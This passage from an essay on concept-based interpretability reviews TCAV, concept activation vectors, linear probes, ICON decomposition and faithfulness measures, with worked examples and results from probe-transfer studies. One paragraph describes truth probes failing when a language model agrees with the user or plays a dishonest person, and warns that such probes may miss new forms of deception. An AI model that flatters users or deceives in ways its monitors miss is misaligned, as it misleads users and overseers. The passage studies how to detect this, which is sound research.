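The argument would fail even with a fairer comparison, because a class can be easier to detect than every concept it depends on. Suppose a representation has 25 entries, one for each of a set of bathroom objects. Each entry is 1 if its object is present and 0 if not, plus noise with variance 1. Half the pictures show bathrooms. Each object appears, independently of the others, in 80% of the bathrooms and 20% of the other pictures. The class score is the sum of the entries.

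On average this sum is 15 higher for bathrooms, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 within each group, so a threshold halfway between the group averages classifies about 92% of pictures correctly. Detecting a single object from the representation is at most about 81% accurate, even when it is known whether the picture shows a bathroom. The class is easier to detect than any object because its score combines 25 weak clues, yet adding any one of the objects raises that score by exactly 1.

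However, if a probe can barely detect a concept, such as screen doors, the importance score for its CAV is weak evidence of whether the concept matters to the model.

### Probes that carry over between datasets

Researchers studying language models have a more direct way to test whether a direction belongs to the model or to the dataset. They fit a linear probe to a model's representations of one set of texts and apply it, unchanged, to another. Many of these probes predict whether a statement or an answer is true. The test measures how well a probe detects a concept, not how important the concept is to the model's predictions, but a CAV that fails to detect its concept on new data can't support a general explanation.

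Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven question-answering datasets. Probes transferred between similar datasets of factual questions but mostly failed between dissimilar ones, such as biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and training on six of the datasets did not fix the poor transfer to the seventh. They conclude that a language model has several incompatible "geometries of truth".

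Calling the directions "orthogonal" overstates the finding. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.3 would indicate that two directions have a good deal in common. A single probe trained on all seven datasets also performed only slightly worse than seven separate probes.

Two later studies found the same benefit from joint training. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes for 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on that dataset but only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Joint training on several datasets gave 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements that were true by definition, by experience, by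 logic, in fiction or in ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

Their probes failed when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. Truth and honesty coincide in most datasets, so a probe trained on them may detect either one. When the training data included these two kinds of lying, one probe could handle every kind tested. Combined with the results of Azizian and colleagues, this suggests that pooling datasets helps with the kinds of data in the pool but gives little assurance about kinds left out. Ying and colleagues likewise warn that a broadly trained probe may miss new forms of deception.

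In most of these studies, the datasets differ in many ways at once, just as ADE20K and Pascal do. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed one thing at a time. They took 500 medical exam questions and had a language model rewrite each in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang, with a right and a wrong answer. They trained probes for four models on textbook-style versions and measured the loss of AUROC on new questions:

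| What changed | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the format of the original exam did not explain the loss, so the probes had apparently learned something about the collection itself. The figure for style is somewhat optimistic, because Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer for each style on the test questions but kept the layer fixed for the other exams. Still, the comparison of ADE20K with Pascal lacks this kind of design.

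The choice of layer can determine whether a probe works on a different dataset. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that were nearly perfect on simple facts from the fourth layer onwards. Up to the tenth layer, the same probes ranked negated facts almost exactly backwards, labelling true statements false and false ones true. In the middle layers they worked on both kinds of fact. This difference did not show in their accuracy on the simple facts.

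The probe's training data also matter. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to estimate how much text a model had left to write. Probes trained on natural text beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 transfers to another dataset, but probes trained on synthetic text did so in only 2 of 28. Results also vary by model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe on Llama kept 81% of its advantage over guessing the most common answer when applied to another dataset, while probes on Gemma and Qwen lost all of theirs.

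Probes for some concepts transfer to new datasets better than probes for truth do. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for grammatical correctness worked across datasets and types of error, with a modest loss of accuracy. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found moderately similar directions for machine-generated text across benchmarks. Probes for learners' language proficiency transferred poorly in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026). Their lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043 on unseen collections, probably because they had picked up the language and topic of the texts.

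An analyst can't tell in advance which kind of concept "stripes" is, so it makes sense to test a CAV on a second dataset before using it. Measuring the angle between two CAVs can't replace this test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which moved probes between models rather than datasets, found that the angle poorly predicted whether a probe still worked and recommends measuring transfer directly.

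If a CAV fails the test, fitting a classifier to examples from several datasets may help, because one dataset can supply counterexamples that another lacks. Pooling datasets does not help a regression that lacks a concept. If datasets A and B are the same size and contain equally many cars, the weight of "car" in the pooled regression is 0.3, which is just the average of its weights in the separate regressions, 0.6 and 0.

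A direction that detects a concept across many datasets may also have little influence on the model's output. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. Directions specific to one kind of data strengthened this preference slightly on average. The general direction weakened it, although it had been the better detector across datasets. The questions were all factual, which favoured the specific directions.

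## Whether a stable explanation shows what the model uses

Drawing more random examples, averaging runs and penalising weights all make estimates more consistent with one another. Critics of the probe's direction and of the choice of pictures question whether the estimates describe the model accurately. Reducing variation improves both consistency and accuracy if the estimates vary around the right value. If they vary around a wrong value, more data can make a score more stable but also more misleading.

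### A score that gets steadier and worse

Let $v^*$ be the direction in which the representation moves when the concept appears, and $v$ the CAV that an analyst estimates. The expected squared distance between them has two parts:

$$E\|v-v^*\|^2 = \|E[v]-v^*\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(v).$$

The first part is systematic error and the second is sampling noise.

Suppose a skin-cancer classifier has a representation with two entries. The first registers an irregular border and the second a timestamp printed on the picture. The class score for melanoma is the first entry, so timestamps have no effect on it. But the clinic that prints timestamps sees lesions with slightly more irregular borders. Pictures with a timestamp have mean $(1.2, 1)$ and pictures without one have mean $(1, 0)$, so the difference of means approaches $(0.2, 1)$ instead of $(0, 1)$.

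The gradient is $(1, 0)$ for every picture. The TCAV score in a single run is therefore 1 if the CAV's first entry comes out positive and 0 if it comes out negative. If that entry varies around 0.2 following a bell curve, the scores behave like this:

| Relative number of examples | Standard deviation of the CAV's first entry | Average TCAV score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
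| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With few examples, the average is close to 0.5, which an analyst would correctly read as no consistent effect. With 400 times as many examples, almost every run returns 1, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that timestamps always raise the melanoma score. The CAV gets closer to $(0, 1)$, but the small remaining error determines the sign of every sensitivity. More runs on the same pictures would not reveal the mistake, but another dataset might, since even exact estimates can differ between datasets.

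### Three claims about a concept

Saying that a concept "matters" to a model can mean three things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The concept is readable from the representation | A probe predicts it on new inputs, including inputs without its usual companions |
| The output is sensitive to the direction found | The class score changes along the CAV more consistently than along CAVs fitted to random examples |
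| The model relies on the concept | The class score changes when the concept changes in the input and everything else stays the same |

The timestamp example meets the standards for readability and sensitivity, but the model does not rely on timestamps. The random CAVs that *Explaining Explainability* uses for comparison often have an average TCAV score very close to 0.5.

It is easy to test whether a model relies on a timestamp, because an analyst can add one to existing pictures and compare the class scores. Concepts such as "female" or "irregular border" can't be edited without changing other parts of the picture. An analyst can try to delete the concept from the model's representation instead, but Kumar and Ahuja warn in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that setting a concept's value to zero may not remove it completely, or may also remove part of another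 concept. They add that it can produce a representation unlike that of any real picture, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how the network normally behaves.

### Readable but not needed

Probe accuracy alone is poor evidence that a model relies on a concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help the networks choose an answer. They trained other networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

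Ravichander and colleagues then used a probe to classify new sentences as past or present tense from each network's representations. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after the past-only training and 82.9% after the mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. They repeated the test for whether the subject was singular or plural, and for whether the object was. Across four types of network and all three properties, the probe's accuracy after the two kinds of training never differed by more than about 2.6 percentage points.

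Much of the information the probe detected came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained. When networks trained on the full dataset started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and in synthetic tests the networks also encoded properties that were pure noise with respect to the task.

The probe was a small neural network with 200 hidden units, so a linear probe might have extracted less information. The comparison still shows that a probe can be equally accurate whether or not using a property could help the model with its training task. This doesn't count against TCAV, which also uses the gradient.

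### Where a probe's score comes from

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation behind a probe's score in a language model and compares it with the computation behind the model's output. Its method, concept-targeted attribution, replaces parts of the network with *transcoders*, which imitate those parts using a large collection of features, only a few of them active at once. Because the replacement is simpler, researchers can follow how each active feature contributes to a chosen number later in the network. That number is usually the score of the next token (a word or piece of a word), but Palit and colleagues use the probe's score, $\theta \cdot h(x)$, where $\theta$ is the probe's direction.

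For each text they traced both numbers and then removed the features that contributed to only one of them, or to both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe's score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
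| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

More than half of the toxicity score can thus disappear without changing the next token, so a report that a language model "detects toxicity" may describe activity that has no effect on that token.

Palit and colleagues go too far in concluding that knowing and saying use separate mechanisms. They selected the first group of features for contributing to the probe's score and not to the next token, so when removing them leaves the token unchanged, that partly just confirms that the tracing works. The features that contributed to both had the largest effect on both concept scores, and removing them often changed the token. The test also counts only changes in the most likely token, so it would miss a shift in probabilities or an effect several words later. In Llama-3.2-1B, an even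 smaller model, removing the features that contributed only to the truthfulness score did not lower that score.

The tracing is more convincing as a way to find out what a probe detects. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal for toxicity. One responded to insults about people's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs, so the probe was largely detecting particular kinds of words. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but responded almost equally to positive and negative texts, so it probably recognised film reviews. Such a feature can make a probe look stable because it recurs from text to text, even though it does not represent the concept.

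### ICON: dividing a layer among all the concepts

Scoring each concept separately can produce another kind of false positive. If a network relies on a patient's sex, a probe or CAV for income may also get a high score because income and sex are correlated. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse all labelled concepts together, along with the outcome the network predicts, to estimate what share of the variance in a layer's representations each one explains.

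Let $H$ be the table of representations, with one row per input, and $C$ the table of concept labels and outcomes. The method first scales every column of both tables to mean 0 and variance 1.

1. A standard technique called partial least squares finds one weighted sum of the representation's entries, $Hu$, and one weighted sum of the concepts, $Cv$, that have the largest possible covariance. Both weight vectors have length 1.
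2. The method subtracts from $H$ whatever $Hu$ predicts and from $C$ whatever $Cv$ predicts, and looks for another pair in what is left. It stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. A regression of $Hu$ on the concepts gives $R^2$, the share of its variance that they explain. With $\gamma$ for the strengths with which the representation's entries follow $Hu$, the pair's share of the layer is
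$$\frac{\|\gamma\|^2\,\operatorname{Var}(Hu)\,R^2}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}.$$
4. The method divides this share among the concepts. It adds them to the regression one at a time, starting with the largest squared weight in $v$, and credits each with only the extra variance it explains.
5. A concept's importance is the sum of its credits over all pairs. The importances and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

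The fourth step prevents many false alarms. Suppose "microscope" (the dark rim of a lens in the picture) has a correlation of 0.9 with $Hu$ and 0.8 with "timestamp", and timestamps have no influence of their own. Scored separately, "microscope" explains 81% of the variance and "timestamp" explains 52%. Scored in order, "microscope" still explains 81%, but "timestamp" explains none of the remainder.

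The same rule can hide a concept that the network does use. If $Hu$ follows the two concepts equally and their correlation is 0.8, the concept that comes first gets 90% of the explained variance and the other gets 10%. A tiny difference in weight decides the order. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not determine how to divide shared variance, and chose this rule because it reduces false positives. The rule can also assign shared variance to the outcome, so a shortcut present in nearly every melanoma picture could be credited to "melanoma".

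### How ICON did against known answers

Rane and colleagues ran the most controlled test, using simulated pictures of coloured shapes. Only 15 of the 100 available concepts influenced the pictures. They found the true importance of these concepts by changing each one in the simulator and measuring the effect on each layer. They trained 90 networks and gave every method the same 500 pictures and 30 concepts. Their error measure runs from 0 for a perfect match with the true importances to 1 for complete disagreement.

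| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Final score | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best competitors were regression measures, so the errors of probes and CAVs in the hidden layers were at least 0.52 and 0.39. The paper notes that some of that gap arises because the true importances are shares of variance and the scores of probes and CAVs are not. Comparing each method with itself is fairer. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes assigned to irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance that ICON assigned to them hardly grew.

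Even a correct ICON score for a hidden layer does not show that the model relies on that concept for its prediction. Concepts that were visible in the pictures but irrelevant to the prediction accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance in the second-to-last hidden layer, but 1% to 2% in the model's final score. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers. For the final score alone, an ordinary regression on all the concepts did as well as ICON.

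They also planted a lens rim in the melanoma pictures used to train skin-cancer classifiers. As the share of melanoma pictures with the rim rose from 0 to 90%, its ICON importance in the final scores, leaving out the unexplained remainder, rose from about 0 to 43%. The network's accuracy also came to depend on the rim, by up to 7 percentage points.

In another test, they looked for timestamps in a network trained without them. As the correlation between timestamps and the lens rim increased across datasets, ICON stayed below 1%, classifier-based CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11%, and difference-of-means CAVs stayed at about 9%. Anyone choosing between the two kinds of CAV by stability would have chosen the difference of means, which was consistently wrong if timestamps had no effect.

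Rane and colleagues assumed that condition, so it needs checking. A network can respond to a mark that was not in its training data. ICON's low figure is some evidence against a large effect, but a rare artefact can matter a good deal and still explain little variance. An artefact that appears in 2% of pictures and raises the class score by half a standard deviation in each accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance. The choice of layers also puts CAVs at a disadvantage. At the final scores, a single CAV can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1, and Rane and colleagues measure importance by the distance from 0.5, so both results count as the maximum.

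The paper's best evidence from real data comes from a network that estimates age from brain scans. A linear probe ranked age first, employment status second and sex third. A separate statistical test looked for concepts that added information about the prediction beyond age and the other concepts tested. It found the three that ICON had ranked highest after age, which did not include employment status or sex.

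### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

If an explanation is faithful, one should be able to use it in place of the model and get similar class scores. Kumar and Ahuja apply this idea to methods that discover concepts automatically, for instance by clustering representations, instead of starting from labelled examples. They work at the network's last layer and compute a substitute score for each class $i$,

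$$\hat f_i(x) = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,a_{ik}(x),$$

where $a_{ik}(x)$ is the activation of the class's $k$-th concept and $\alpha_{ik}$ the importance that the method reports for it. Nothing is left to fit, so wrong importances count against the explanation. After converting the scores to probabilities $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$, they average $\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-\hat p_i|$ over all pictures. The result is 0 if the explanation reproduces the model exactly and at most 1.

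The researchers tested the measure by starting with a perfect explanation, the network's own last-layer weights, and degrading it in stages. Random importances raised the error from 0 to 0.862, and random directions then raised it to 0.883. An earlier measure still gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it did not use the importances. Agreement on the most likely class was also a poor guide, since it remained at 97.5% with random importances.

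They then tested seven discovery methods on a ResNet50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes each representation using a few active components), had an error of 0.195. Three others scored 0.878, 0.882 and 0.932, about as badly as the fully random explanation, so a reader can't add up the concepts they show and arrive at the model's answer. Their rankings of concepts may still be useful, because some methods report sensitivities or shares of credit, which need not work as multipliers in a sum.

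The measure also applies to regressions on labelled concepts at the last layer, though for Interpretable Basis Decomposition the substitute would leave out the remainder. The benchmark's error figures do not apply to these regressions. Kumar and Ahuja attribute many of the failures to directions that a method finds in pictures of one class and then uses on all the others, whereas a labelled concept normally has a single CAV shared by all classes. However, labelled directions follow people's vocabulary and may leave more of the score unexplained. The measure does not apply to TCAV scores, because a share of positive signs is not a weight.

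A low error would also not show that the concepts are named correctly. Even random directions can reproduce every class score with suitable weights, if they are independent and there are as many of them as the representation has entries.

### Why stability is still needed

An estimate that changes from run to run is hard to check against a known answer. Suppose an analyst scores many concepts twice, with fresh examples each time, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of $r$. The correlation between one set and the true importances can then be at most $\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.71 if $r$ is 0.5 and 0.32 if $r$ is 0.1. A method could therefore be right on average and still fail every comparison with a known answer. Even if $r$ is 1, the scores may be unrelated to the true importances. This supports Kim and colleagues' use of consistency to filter out meaningless CAVs, but passing the filter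 doesn't confirm that a CAV shows what the model uses.

A study of electrocardiograms illustrates the difference, although its design is weak. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The researchers drew new examples for both sides of the concept dataset 200 times. The TCAV score for irregular heartbeat timing was significantly positive in an early layer and significantly negative in a middle one. Both results held when they fitted the CAVs using only recordings without the disorder. Two repeatable results with opposite signs do not settle whether the network uses irregular timing as evidence of fibrillation. Altering the timing in the recordings might have settled it, but the researchers did not do this.

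Jennah and colleagues put more emphasis on retraining. Among five networks trained from different starting points, some gave significant results in the opposite direction from others for four of the nine combinations of concept and layer. These reversals are weak evidence about errors in the estimates, because the networks may use the concepts differently. Jennah and colleagues count three combinations as replicated, but one of these was not significant in their reference network, so only two meet their own rule.

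Tests with planted features provide the best evidence that concept explanations can be right. In Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, the TCAV scores tracked each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. Scores that reflected only the choice of example pictures would not be expected to track differences between networks. Piratla and colleagues' test with planted tags gave a similar result for U-ACE.

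These tests mainly show that a method responds when a model relies on a feature, but they also need to show that it does not respond otherwise. In the skin-cancer tests, the raw scores of probes and of CAVs from the difference of means also rose once a network had learned to use the lens rim. But the same methods assigned importance to the rim in a network trained on images without one.

Planted features, such as captions, are also easier to isolate than features that appear together in natural images, such as horses and pastures. A method that recovers a caption correctly can therefore still misidentify a pasture as a horse.
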